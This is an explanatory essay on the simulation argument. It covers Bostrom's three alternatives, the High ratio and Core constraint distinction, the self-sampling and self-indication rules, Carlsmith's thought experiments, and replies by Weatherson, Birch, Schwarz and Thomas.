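# "Simulation arguments" (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, and Jessica Taylor on anthropic reasoning

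## Bostrom's argument and the two authors

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world and our minds are processes running on a computer that a more advanced civilisation built. It resembles older philosophical scenarios, such as a brain in a vat that a scientist feeds false experiences. For most of those scenarios, the best anyone can say is that we cannot rule them out. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more ambitiously, from premises about future technology that many people already accept, that at least one of three claims must be true, one of which is the simulation hypothesis. Philosophers still dispute whether his argument works and how much credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) we should give the hypothesis.

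"Simulation arguments" (2022) is a long essay on this dispute that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published on his blog. He reused the title for the second chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), but rewrote the text entirely. He thinks the usual form of the argument fails and that a different form does better.

Jessica Taylor is a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Her work includes decision theory, mathematical foundations, and anthropics, the study of what you can infer from existing as an observer of a certain kind. Searches found no 2022 piece by her on simulation.

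### The three alternatives

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, begins by assuming what he calls substrate-independence, the view that a conscious mind does not have to run on biological neurons. He needs only the modest claim that if a computer reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, the result would have experiences. He does not defend this assumption. Below, "sim" means a simulated person with conscious experience, and "non-sim" means anyone who is not simulated.

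He then estimates how much computation such minds would need. Published guesses for the human brain range from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom supposes that about 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, and he estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His figures multiply out to about ten times that.) He compares this with a computer the mass of a large planet, which by one rough estimate could perform 10^42 operations per second using designs that engineers can already describe. Even with the arithmetic corrected, such a computer could simulate tens of thousands of human histories per second. As Bostrom points out, an error of a few orders of magnitude makes no difference here.

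The estimate covers little besides brains, because a simulation has to include only what its inhabitants could notice. The simulators could omit the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope. Computers inside the simulation are harder to simplify, since people rely on their hidden workings and can check the results, so simulators might have to model them down to the logic gates. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) responds to critics who object that simulating a whole universe would take too much computing power. He agrees that it might, but says his argument doesn't require simulating a whole universe.

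With computing power out of the way as an obstacle, Bostrom concludes that at least one of these is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level of technology survive to maturity, the "posthuman" stage at which they have most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no mature civilisations run a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim.

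The support for this is a short piece of algebra. Let *p* be the share of civilisations that reach maturity, *w* the share of mature civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations and do so, and *N* the average number that each of those runs. For every real history there are then, on average, *pwN* simulated ones. If *H* people live in an average history before maturity, the simulated share of all people with human-type experiences is

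simulated share = *pwNH* / (*pwNH* + *H*) = *pwN* / (*pwN* + 1).

Suppose that 1% of civilisations reach maturity and run simulations, and that these civilisations run 1,000 simulations each on average, with each simulation as populous as a real history. Out of 100 civilisations, one runs simulations, so there are 100 real histories and 1,000 simulated ones, and 10 in every 11 people are sims. The formula gives the same answer, since *pwN* is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and 10/(10 + 1) is 10/11.

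The simulated share falls to a half only when *pwN* falls to 1. If willing civilisations run a million simulations each, this happens when only one civilisation in a million both matures and runs them. Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed allow for far more than a million simulations each. So either *p* or *w* is very close to zero, which gives the first or the second alternative, or the simulated share is very close to one.

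The algebra has a gap, because *H* cancels only if simulated histories have about as many people as real ones on average. Suppose that the civilisations that run simulations had unusually small populations before maturity, a thousandth of the general average, and that they faithfully simulate their own past. The 10 in the example above would become 0.01, and only about 1 person in 100 would be a sim. Bostrom and Kulczycki published a correction in 2011, *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, which keeps the three-part conclusion. The gap seems minor, since anyone exploiting it would have to explain why the simulating civilisations had such small early populations, and the difference would have to be large enough to cancel an enormous *N*.

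An infinite universe poses a further problem, since it may contain infinitely many sims and infinitely many non-sims, leaving the simulated share undefined. Bostrom set this problem aside in 2003. In the FAQ, he later proposed counting within a sphere and taking the limit of the simulated share as the sphere grows. If we are sims, the sphere is centred on the computer that ultimately runs us, at the bottom level of reality. He adds that cosmologists need some such measure anyway. In a large enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, so cosmologists can test a theory only by how typical it makes our observations.

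### What the argument does and does not establish

The simulation argument is the argument for the three-way disjunction. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are sims. A person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis by holding that nearly all civilisations die out early, or that mature ones have little interest in simulating people like us. Bostrom reports that people often tell him they accept the argument and find it obvious which alternative is true, but they disagree about which one it is. He thinks many of them are overconfident. In 2003 he suggested dividing credence roughly evenly among the three.

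Evidence against one alternative therefore supports the others. If we found a hazard that destroys almost every advanced civilisation, we would have less reason to think we are sims. If humanity began running ancestor-simulations, that would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives, and Bostrom concludes that we would then have to accept the third.

One objection is that the argument undermines itself. Our evidence about what computers can do comes from the world we observe, and if that world is simulated, the evidence may not apply to computers outside it. Bostrom replies that if we are not in a simulation, the evidence is good and the argument holds, and if we are in one, the third alternative is true anyway. The second claim does not strictly follow if the third alternative is read as a claim about population shares, because we could be sims without almost everyone like us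 being a sim. Our being sims would still entail the simulation hypothesis, which is the part most readers found surprising.

### High ratio and Core constraint

The algebra is about populations, and a conclusion about you requires a further step. Carlsmith gives the two parts separate names, which make most of the later debate easier to follow.

- **High ratio** is the claim that sims in a position like ours greatly outnumber non-sims in such a position.
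- **Core constraint** is the rule that, if High ratio is true, we are probably sims.

Bostrom's formula and his estimates of computing power concern only High ratio. For Core constraint, he relies on an indifference principle, which divides your credence equally among the observers you might be. Someone could accept all his empirical premises and still reject the conclusion by rejecting this principle, or accept the principle and deny that so many sims will ever exist.

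Both claims depend heavily on what counts as "a position like ours". Carlsmith begins by counting anyone with roughly human, roughly twenty-first-century experiences. Bostrom has a related reason for concentrating on ancestor-simulations. He finds it less clear that a principle of indifference applies across observers with very different experiences.

High ratio counts people rather than simulations. Simulators might save effort by giving one person a full mind and filling the rest of the world with unconscious extras. Each such simulation adds only one sim, while a complete ancestor-simulation adds about 100 billion. Bostrom points out that single-person simulations would therefore have to be about 100 billion times as common as complete ones before most sims lived in them.

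The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would make High ratio false. In his version of the argument, either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims. Carlsmith lists four main candidates:

- Sims cannot be conscious.
- Sims with experiences like ours take too much computing power, even for a mature civilisation.
- Too few civilisations reach maturity.
- Too few mature civilisations choose to create many such sims.

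Bostrom sets aside the consciousness worry by assumption and the computing worry by estimate. The remaining two worries are the first and second of his three alternatives. This makes his three-way conclusion narrower than Chalmers's. Someone who doubts that a computer could ever feel anything can accept Bostrom's algebra without accepting that one of his three claims must be true.

The last blocker requires a great deal of agreement among civilisations that have never met. Many humans would run ancestor-simulations if they had the resources, so the blocker holds only if nearly every mature civilisation enforces a ban or nearly all of their wealthy members lose the desire. Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that a civilisation that cannot rule out being simulated should avoid running conscious simulations of its own, because they might exhaust the computers it runs on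 or provoke whoever controls those computers into shutting it down. This is a good reason to abstain, and each civilisation could act on it without a treaty, but almost all of them would have to do so. If one civilisation in 10,000 ignored it and ran a million ancestor-simulations, about 99% of people with experiences like ours would still be sims.

Katja Grace, who has also written on anthropics, disputes High ratio because even projects that need very few resources compete with astronomically many others for a finite supply. She therefore thinks that minds who believe they are at a given place in history are mostly right, by her guess at least a thousand to one. This is a useful check on the thought that simulations are bound to happen because they would take so few resources. However, her odds are an average over all apparent places in history, and ours could be an exception. One commenter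 on her argument illustrated this with made-up figures. If 10^12 people live before ancestor-simulations become feasible, and the long future afterwards holds 10^18 simulated minds, then only one in 10,000 of those minds has to be under the illusion of living in the early period for the deluded to outnumber the real early people by a hundred to one. Whether a future civilisation would want even that many deluded minds depends on its motives, about which nobody has much evidence.

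### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

The question of whether High ratio is true involves anthropics as well as technology and motives, because your own existence may be evidence about how many observers there are. There are two competing rules for reasoning about this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you treat worlds with more observers who could be you as more likely, other things equal.

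Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they create one non-sim in a white room. On tails, they create one non-sim and nine sims, all in white rooms that look the same from inside. You know the set-up, and you wake up in a white room.

Under SIA, ten people could be you if the coin landed tails and only one if it landed heads, so the odds move from even to ten to one in favor of tails, and your credence in tails is 10/11. Nine of the ten people in the tails case are sims, so your credence in being a sim is 10/11 × 9/10, or 9/11, about 82%. Under SSA, with the people in white rooms as the reference class, you were certain to find yourself in a white room whichever way the coin fell, so you learn nothing about the coin. Your credence in tails stays at 1/2, and your credence in being a sim is 1/2 × 9/10, or 45%.

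Both rules satisfy Core constraint here, since both assign a 90% probability to your being a sim if the coin landed tails. They differ on how likely the world full of sims is.

SSA also depends on who belongs in the reference class. Suppose the heads world also contains nine people in black rooms. This changes nothing under SIA, because you can see that you are not one of them. Under SSA, if the class includes them, you had a one in ten chance of a white room on heads and were certain to get one on tails, so your credence in tails rises to 10/11. If the class excludes them, your credence stays at one half. Carlsmith regards this dependence as a scandal, since no one has a principled account of where the class should end. He defends SIA in the first chapter of his thesis, while Bostrom favours a version of SSA. The standard objection to SIA is the "Presumptuous Philosopher", who becomes almost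 certain, before any astronomical test, of whichever theory of the cosmos contains the most people in our situation. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting that result.

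## Why a large number of sims may not make you one

If High ratio is true, sims in a position like ours greatly outnumber non-sims, and it is tempting to conclude straight away that you are probably a sim. Much of Carlsmith's essay is about what could justify that step. He uses the name Type 1 for arguments that start from our ordinary picture of the world, add a future full of sims, and then claim that you can't tell which of the people in the picture is you. Since most of the candidates are sims, you probably are too. He thinks arguments of this type fail, and he makes the case through a series of invented examples. (In his thesis, Carlsmith reuses the label for arguments that treat Bostrom's claims about computing power as likely to be true. The sense here is the essay's.)

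### White rooms, squids and a bookshelf

The series begins with a case where the reasoning works. You wake up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. Someone named Bob has left a sign explaining that he created nine sims and one non-sim, put each in a white room with the same sign, and gave each a different number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat. If you believe Bob, your credence in being a sim should be about 90%. The 3 distinguishes you from the other nine people, but it isn't evidence about whether you're a sim, because the non-sim was as likely to get it as any given sim. Carlsmith doesn't insist on exactly 90%, only that you not be strangely confident that you're the one non-sim, or the seventh sim Bob made.

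Now suppose Bob's sign describes nine sims who are squid-people with tentacle arms and one non-sim who is human. You look down and see human hands. If the sign is true, nine of the ten people in the rooms are still sims, but none of those sims sees human hands, so your credence in being a sim should be near zero.

Both conclusions follow from the usual rule for updating on evidence. You start with odds of nine to one in favour of being a sim, then multiply them by how likely your observations are for a sim relative to a non-sim. That factor is one for the 3, which leaves the odds unchanged, and zero for the human hands, which rules out being a sim.

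Carlsmith then asks which of these rooms our situation resembles. He imagines that humans are the only intelligent life in a finite universe and that their stable world government bans all simulations except those of squid-people. Vast numbers of squid sims will exist, some of them living through what looks to them like the early history of a squid civilisation. A human who believes all this is like someone in the second room. She knows that sims far outnumber non-sims and that she isn't a sim. The same holds if the government allows human sims but runs them all at a visibly lower resolution than our experience, or makes them all much happier and better-looking than anyone alive today.

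His last variant, "Flawed ancestor sims", is close to the scenario Bostrom has in mind. The government tries hard to simulate its own past accurately, but much of the detail has been lost. Most of the simulated people never existed, and the rest are reconstructions from patchy records. No sim will ever see the exact set of books on Carlsmith's shelf.

Carlsmith thinks that treating the books like the number 3, as a detail that someone was bound to have, misdescribes how we arrive at our picture of the world. He begins with a man named Joe in a room with these particular books, rather than with unspecified humans who have twenty-first-century experiences. He then fills in California, the Earth, its past and its future, and only afterward adds the ancestor-simulations, specifying that nobody in them sees these books. When he asks where he is in this picture, there is only one candidate. It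 is as if Bob had added to his first sign that the non-sim drew the 3.

This looks like too easy a way to escape the conclusion, and Carlsmith agrees. To show what is wrong with it, he describes a scientist who has built a scanner that records everything a person experiences inside a certain white room. If she presses a red button in the room, the machine will create nine sims whose experiences there are exactly like hers, including seeing the button and planning to press it. (For the sims, the button does nothing.) She walks in, intending to press it. Her picture of the world now includes ten people who see exactly what she sees, and she cannot tell which of them she is. A credence of about 90% that she is a sim seems right.

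Carlsmith then supposes that the scanner has a small fault. It cannot copy the random speckles of light in her visual field, so each sim gets its own pattern. By the bookshelf reasoning, she can pick out one speckle, recall that no sim will see it, and press the button confident that she is not a sim. Carlsmith finds this silly. If she read in a student's note on the scanner that it now copied the speckles perfectly, her credence that she is a sim would have to jump from almost nothing to 90% because of a detail that seems irrelevant. In the thesis, Carlsmith raises the number of sims to a billion and reports that he would be just as uneasy if the button had only a one in ten chance of being pressed.

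The speckles play the same role as the books, so if the scientist should worry, he should too. But a Type 1 argument can't explain why, because in both cases there is only one place the person could be, given their picture of the world. The reason to worry has to come from outside that picture. Carlsmith looks for it in how likely other, similar worlds were to begin with, which is the basis of what he calls Type 2 arguments.

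Some people would not worry about being sims even if the copies were perfect. They would say that the sims will run on laptops in the office next door, while they themselves are in this one. Carlsmith calls this "indexical dogmatism", since it assumes which person in the world is "me" without basing that on anything the person observes. It resembles a common objection to Bostrom, that we might be an early generation whose sims do not exist yet. Bostrom answers that if everybody guesses that they belong to an early generation, almost everybody will guess wrong. That is a good answer when all the guessers have the same evidence, as the perfect copies do, but not when their evidence differs. In the squid rooms, nine people out of ten would be wrong if everyone guessed "non-sim", but that is no reason for the one with human hands to doubt his guess.

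### The indifference principle

Bostrom's bridge from populations to persons is what he calls a "bland indifference principle". Let *f* be the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who are sims. Suppose you know that *f* is *x*, and you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are more or less likely than other human-type experiences to belong to a sim. Then your credence in being a sim should be *x*:

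Cr(SIM | *f* = *x*) = *x*.

He supports this with an analogy. If 60% of people carry a stretch of junk DNA with no noticeable effects, and you know nothing else relevant, your credence that you carry it should be 60%. He also argues that if you knew everyone with experiences like yours was a sim, you could deduce that you were one, so it would be odd if your credence did not approach certainty as the fraction who were sims rose through 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

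The principle's result depends heavily on the condition that you have no further information, as the squid law shows. Suppose that one human civilisation will simulate 1,000 squid civilisations of its own size. If the reference class is observers with human-type experiences, none are sims, so the principle gives you a credence of zero that you are a sim. If the reference class is creatures who seem to be living early in their civilisation's history, 1,000 out of every 1,001 are sims, so the principle gives 99.9%, even though the facts about the world are the same.

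If you can reject the second answer because you know that all the sims are squids and you are not, then Carlsmith should also be free to use his knowledge that no sim sees his books. If that knowledge doesn't count, someone has to explain why the ratio of sims to non-sims, which comes from the same picture of the world, still does. Bostrom's wording doesn't settle what information you "have". Restricting the principle to human-type experiences avoids the squid result without explaining it.

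Carlsmith later proposed allowing any reference class, as long as the rest of your evidence is no more likely for a sim in that class than for a non-sim. That removes one arbitrary choice, but someone still has to show that our evidence meets this condition.

 

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, doubts that anyone can. He imagines a rational woman who knows that 90% of human-like beings are sims, and who remembers an evening so peculiar that hardly anyone else can have had one like it. He defines a "suman" as either a human who has had such an evening or a sim who has not. Since almost nobody has had one, almost all sims are sumans and almost no humans are, so about 90% of human-like beings are sumans. She doesn't know whether she is a suman, so the principle seems to give her a credence of about 90% in being one. But she has had the evening, so she is a suman only if she is human.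 She ends up about 90% confident that she is a sim and about 90% confident that she is human.

The obvious response is that the evening is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is a sim. Weatherson accepts that the principle might hold for her credences before she considers her particular evidence. But to apply it to her present credences, Bostrom also needs the premise that none of her evidence bears on whether she is a sim. Weatherson sees no reason to grant this. Even if she has no reason to think that the evidence favours one side, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to think it favours neither. Her evidence may also include more than her experiences. If it includes the fact that light is striking her eyes, it rules out her being a sim, since sims have no eyes in the relevant sense.

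Bostrom's reply, *The simulation argument* (2005), addresses both the invented property and the claim that evidence goes beyond experience. On the latter, he argues that anyone who knew that nearly all people with experiences like ours were sims would have grounds to distrust her senses about one narrow matter, what she is physically made of. Carlsmith quotes a parallel from Chalmers, in which seeing a zebra is normally good evidence that a zebra is there, but not if you know that most zoos use holograms. Bostrom's reply seems right. Whatever evidence a person's eyes normally provide, she could not keep relying on it in the same way after learning that almost everyone who relies on it is mistaken.

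The suman example is also weaker than it looks. Suppose there are 900 sims and 100 humans, and one in every hundred of each has had a peculiar evening. Of the ten people who have, nine are sims and one is a suman. Her credence in being a sim therefore stays at 90% after the evening, and her credence in being a suman falls to 10%, with no contradiction. Weatherson can still demand a reason to assume that such evenings are equally common among sims and humans. That is plausible for a stubbed toe, but it is an assumption about the world and does not follow from indifference alone.

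Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, extends his doubts to the case of perfect copies. He argues against Adam Elga's principle that you should divide your credence equally among people whose situations you cannot tell apart. Weatherson objects that following such principles confuses uncertainty with risk, because it means treating ignorance of the odds as knowledge that they are equal. This is a fair objection to a credence of exactly 90%, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's more modest claim that the scientist should not be confident she is the original.

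### Selective scepticism

Even if indifference is reasonable, Bostrom's argument uses it alongside detailed claims about what computers can do. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that these do not fit together. He identifies three claims that cannot all be true:

- **Good Evidence:** science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
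- **Impoverished Evidence:** nothing in our evidence bears on whether we are sims, so it does not support even the claim that we have two physically real hands.
- **Parity of Evidence:** we know at least as much about our own physical make-up as about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the first to show that vast numbers of sims are possible, and the second to apply the indifference principle. He therefore has to reject the third, and trust physicists' estimates for planet-sized computers while doubting that his own hands are real. Carlsmith points out that Bostrom's simulators save computing power by faking distant stars, so if the stars we see are real, that is evidence against our being in such a simulation. By everyday standards, we have much better evidence that the stars are real than we have for any estimate of a planet-sized computer's speed.

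A sim could not safely infer a minimum for the computing power outside from the computers it knows about. Even if a simulated computer cannot outperform the real machine that runs it, Birch argues that the simulators need not build a powerful virtual computer. They only have to give someone the experience of reading about one. A sim could safely infer only that some civilisation was able to run at least one simulation.

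Birch allows one exception, taken from Elga. If a sim and a non-sim in the same world have exactly the same experiences, you can be unsure which you are and keep your beliefs about that world, since both of you hold the same ones. But if you know that bananas look a different colour to the sim, being unsure which one you are makes you unsure what colour bananas are. This gives Birch a reason to treat perfect copies differently from imperfect ones, a distinction that Carlsmith's example of the speckles makes look arbitrary. However, the reason covers only the details that differ, so doubt about the speckles doesn't justify doubt about physics.

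Bostrom has to assume that sims and non-sims have equally reliable evidence about computing, and Birch sees no reason to expect that. His objection seems too strong for ancestor-simulations, since simulators who want to recreate their own past have a reason to copy its physics. But he is right about simulations in general, because our simulators need not be trying to recreate their past.

The FAQ answers the self-undermining objection by saying that Bostrom's conclusion holds whether or not we are in a simulation. Birch had considered whether a version of this reply helps here too. He grants that it may support the claim that either we are sims or one of Bostrom's original three alternatives is true. But he denies that it forces anyone to raise their credence in being a sim, because we would know only that the simulated fraction is *x* *if* we are not sims. He compares this to learning that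 60% of people carry the junk DNA from a source that gives reliable information only to non-carriers. He sees no reason why that should make you at least 60% confident that you are a carrier.

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, a commenter named Benja showed that if you accept the conditional, your credence in being a sim should be at least *x*. The conditional is true in just two kinds of case. In the first, the fraction is *x*, and your credence should be *x* by the principle that Birch grants for the sake of argument. In the second, the fraction is something else and you are a sim, so your credence should be 1. Your overall credence is a weighted average of *x* and 1, so it cannot be less than *x*. If *x* is 60% and you give the first case a weight of 80%, your credence should be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or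 68%.

Birch joined the discussion and conceded that the paper contained an error. He proposed to repair it by adding that in the first case your evidence about the fraction is also accurate. His reasoning was that accurate evidence is more likely if you are not a sim, so your credence might fall below *x*. The repair does not work as he states it, because he defines evidence as accurate when the fraction is what it appears to be. The fraction appears to be *x*, so adding that the evidence is accurate only repeats that the fraction is *x* and cannot change your credence.

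Benja thought Birch really disagreed with the original indifference principle. If a gene causes black hair and yours is red, hearing that 60% of people carry it should not make you 60% confident that you do. Likewise, if few sims would make the observations we do, the principle does not apply to us. Benja suggested counting only people to whom physics looks much as it does in the world outside. The principle would then be hard to dispute, and the argument would be about how many such sims exist.

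So the FAQ's reply survives Birch's formal objection, but it does not answer the charge of selective scepticism. It shows that doubts about our evidence do not by themselves let us dismiss the simulation hypothesis, but it does not explain why we should keep the part of our picture that contains sims and give up the part in which we are not sims. Carlsmith also uses numbers to illustrate an uncomfortable consequence of the reply. Suppose you are 99% confident in Bostrom's claims about computing power, and you assign a third of that 99%, plus all of the remaining 1%, to being a sim. Then, conditional on being a sim, you must be 33/34 (about 97%) confident that those claims hold in an outside world you have never observed.

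## Arguments from prior probability, and how high the credence should be

Carlsmith's Type 2 argument compares your picture of the world with others in which someone sees exactly what you see. The comparison needs a prior, the probability you would give each possible world before making any observations.

### Ten versions of one world

Suppose the world contains one real twenty-first century and nine realistic but imperfect simulations of it, all with the same number of people. Somewhere in it, a man named Joe is looking at a particular set of books. He could be in any of ten places, so there are ten versions of this world to consider. The argument has three steps:

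1. Before any observation, the ten versions deserve about the same probability. Nothing about the books makes them likelier to turn up in the real century than in any given simulation.
2. Joe's observations leave the odds unchanged. Every version contains someone with exactly his experiences. Every version also has the same number of people, so SSA and SIA agree.
3. Joe should therefore end up with equal credence in all ten, which leaves at most 10% for the version in which he is not a sim.

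If Joe gives 5% credence to being a non-sim in a world with nine simulations, he must give at least 45% to being a sim in such a world. The rest can go to very different worlds, including ones without sims. With a billion simulations instead of nine, he can give only a tiny credence to being a non-sim in a world full of sims. This limit is the Core constraint.

Carlsmith calls the ten versions "structurally similar" because they fit the same abstract description and differ only in the details. To favour the real century, Joe would have to be confident, before seeing anything, that these particular books belong at the bottom level of reality. This also answers the charge of selective scepticism. Joe gives up his belief about where he is, which varies across the ten versions, but keeps his belief about the ratio of sims to non-sims because that ratio is the same in all of them.

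The argument doesn't give the same support to ordinary sceptical scenarios. A world that consists only of your mind has a very different structure from a world with planets and physical laws, so the argument doesn't require you to treat the two alike. Carlsmith suggests one reason to treat them differently. With no laws to constrain your experiences, the lone-mind hypothesis spreads its probability over every possible sequence of them, and most of those sequences are chaotic. The order you actually find is therefore strong evidence against it.

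The argument does apply to the squid law, provided that the squid sims will not know they are sims. Carlsmith describes worlds in which one species simulates a second, which wrongly expects to simulate a third. Humans who expect to simulate squids could be the first species or the second. If each such world has one real planet and a billion simulated ones, they should think they are probably the second. Your human hands show that you are not a squid, but the sims could still be human. Carlsmith finds this counterintuitive and would like a reason to treat the squid case differently from ancestor-simulations, but he has not found one.

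In his thesis, Carlsmith states the argument more formally. It applies to any class of observers you know you belong to, provided that the indifference principle holds for that class and the rest of your evidence doesn't change the result. If a world has 999,999 sims for every non-sim in such a class, your credence that you are in that world and are a non-sim can be at most one in a million, even if you are certain of the ratio. If your credence in the ratio is 20%, the limit is one in five million. This limit doesn't depend on Bostrom's estimates of computing power, so Carlsmith thinks this version is less vulnerable to objections like Birch's, though the estimates still affect how likely a world full of sims is.

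### Which worlds count as similar

The first step is the weakest. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a well-known puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If you spread your credence evenly over side lengths, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. But these are also the cubes with faces under a quarter of a square foot and volumes under an eighth of a cubic foot, so spreading your credence evenly over areas gives 1/4, and over volumes gives 1/8. Treating similar possibilities alike gives no definite answer until someone chooses how to describe them.

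Descriptions of worlds raise the same problem. "Some observers have some thoughts" fits both ordinary worlds and lone-mind worlds, and nobody wants to treat those alike. Or suppose we plan to create only sims who are much happier than we are. The rival possibility is that we are the happier sims of some very unhappy people. To compare the two, you need a view about how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds, which you can't get from structural similarity.

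Bostrom thinks his indifference principle escapes such puzzles because it concerns only which observer you are. Carlsmith replies that this holds when the world is fixed and several people in it have identical experiences, but Joe is choosing between different worlds. The ten versions of his world seem similar enough to compare safely. Confidence should fall as the description gets more abstract, and in the squid case the description is already quite abstract.

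### An epistemic Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make paying worthwhile. Carlsmith worries that Type 2 reasoning leads to an epistemic version, in which a vast number of observers replaces the vast reward.

The priors need not be equal. Suppose you think that a world in which humans simulate 1,000 planets of squids is ten times as likely as any one version of a world in which another species simulates 1,000 planets of humans, with you on a particular planet. There are 1,000 such versions, so the odds that you are a sim are still 1,000 to 10, or 100 to 1. With enough sims, the number of versions outweighs almost any prior that favors your being real.

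Suppose all your evidence is against sims: simulations appear impossibly expensive, the government has banned them, humans are the only life in a finite universe, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. In another possible world, an advanced civilisation runs an enormous number of simulations of people with exactly this evidence. If that world is a trillion times less likely but contains a trillion trillion such people, the same reasoning makes you almost certain that you are one of the simulated people. Evidence against sims would then be useless, and so would evidence against demons, since a world could contain enormous numbers of people whom demons deceive.

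You can block this by applying the argument only to worlds with the same number of observers. That is enough for Core constraint, and it lets you give the larger world as low a prior as you like. Carlsmith accepts that you can restrict the argument this way but suspects that doing so hides the problem. Type 2 reasoning appeals to him because each additional person like you is another opportunity for your observations to occur, and this is just as true when the numbers differ. This is also his main reason for favouring SIA, so the restriction comes more naturally to people who reject SIA than to him.

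### Whether anyone can argue about priors

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that a prior is whatever you believed before your first observation, so no essay can change it. The reader argued that if reading changes your mind, you are updating on evidence, and added that the point of Bayesian reasoning is that people with different priors eventually converge.

Convergence requires evidence that is more likely on one hypothesis than on another. Joe's observations are equally likely in all ten versions of his world, so his prior matters permanently. If he starts at nine to one in favour of being a sim, he stays there however long he looks.

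The complaint about timing also seems mistaken. Nobody was born with a probability for every possible world, but a prior in this sense is a way of checking whether your present opinions are consistent. Someone who thinks her lottery ticket is more likely to win than any other can see her mistake by asking whether she would have thought so before she knew which ticket was hers. She doesn't need to learn anything new about the lottery.

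The reader is still partly right, because a person can reject Carlsmith's prior without being inconsistent. She could favour the hypothesis that she is real before observing anything, and never encounter a fact that contradicted her.

### The case for a low prior

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defended such a prior in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026). He considers two kinds of sceptical scenario that everyone dismisses. In one, the parts of the world we haven't observed are utterly unlike the parts we have, as when everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. In the other, our senses deceive us, as when you are really Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating a café. There are at least as many plum-jam worlds as normal ones, yet we give them negligible credence, so counting possibilities cannot determine a prior.

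Schwarz thinks simulations belong with these scenarios. If the tables in a simulation are not real tables, our senses deceive us. Chalmers argues that they would be real tables made of computation. Schwarz replies that even then there would be a hidden layer of reality outside the simulation, and that we should not add layers without need.

Schwarz's second premise is that our experience is more likely if we are not sims, because most of the programs that could generate a subject's experiences would generate poor and chaotic ones. He sees no reason to assume anything in advance about simulators' aims, such as that they would want coherent experiences. He also sees no reason to assume that there are any simulators, since the computer could have formed by chance.

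The second premise bears on simulations in general, but it does little to undermine Core constraint. If High ratio is true, the world already contains huge numbers of sims with experiences as orderly as ours, however many chaotic programs are possible. The appeal to extra layers is also weaker here than it looks. If Joe believes that humanity will run a billion ancestor-simulations, he already believes in two layers, and supposing that he is in the simulated one doesn't add another.

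Schwarz also rejects indifference because of Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from random motions of matter, complete with false memories. Some physical theories predict many more of these than ordinary people, so if you are indifferent about which you are, you conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But our physics also includes the claim that we live on a planet, which is false if we are Boltzmann brains. Schwarz concludes that we must give up either indifference or our trust in physics, and he gives up indifference. Someone could avoid the strict contradiction by stating physics impersonally, as the claim that there is a planet with people on it, but they would still have to explain why a Boltzmann brain should trust its physics.

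That leaves Schwarz's basic conviction that rationality requires trusting ordinary methods by default. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who thinks we are sims, and he sees no need to argue on the sceptic's terms. The drawback of his view is clearest in the case of the scientist with the red button. If sceptical scenarios always start with negligible credence, she can expect to create a billion perfect copies of herself and stay confident that she is the original. Someone who finds that acceptable can consistently reject Core constraint.

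### The expected number of sims

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, goes much further than Carlsmith and argues that we are far more likely to be sims than not. His argument requires only that, *if you are not a sim*, the expected ratio of sims to non-sims is high among people whose world is broadly like ours. It does not require High ratio to be probable.

Suppose that if you are not a sim, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever creates sims and a 10% chance that there will be 100 sims for every non-sim. The expected ratio of sims to non-sims is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. For every nine units of credence on being a non-sim in a world without sims, you should have one unit on being a non-sim in a world with 100 sims per non-sim. Core constraint then requires 100 units on being a sim in the second kind of world. The odds that you are a sim are therefore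 at least 100 to 10, the same as the expected ratio.

In general, for each possible ratio *r*, your credence in being a sim in a world with that ratio must be *r* times your credence in being a non-sim in one. Adding these up gives

odds of being a sim ≥ expected ratio, given that you are not a sim.

This argument uses our evidence about computers only on the assumption that we are not sims. On that assumption, the evidence is about the bottom level of reality, so the argument does not undermine itself in the way critics say Bostrom's does.

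Carlsmith accepts the algebra but denies that we have to accept the premise. Before hearing the argument, you might be 99% confident that nobody will ever create sims, and give 1% to being a non-sim in a world with a billion sims for every non-sim. The 1% violates Core constraint. Thomas fixes this by keeping the two figures in proportion and shrinking both to almost nothing. Carlsmith points out that you could instead leave the 99% alone and move nearly all of the 1% to being a sim. The expected ratio of sims to non-sims, given that you are not a sim, then falls to about 0.01, and the odds that you are a sim are only about 1 to 99, which also satisfies Thomas's inequality.

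Thomas thanks Carlsmith in the published version, *Simulation Expectation* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), but does not discuss this objection. He still holds that we can judge from ordinary empirical considerations how likely it is that many sims exist if we are not sims ourselves, which is the step that Carlsmith disputes.

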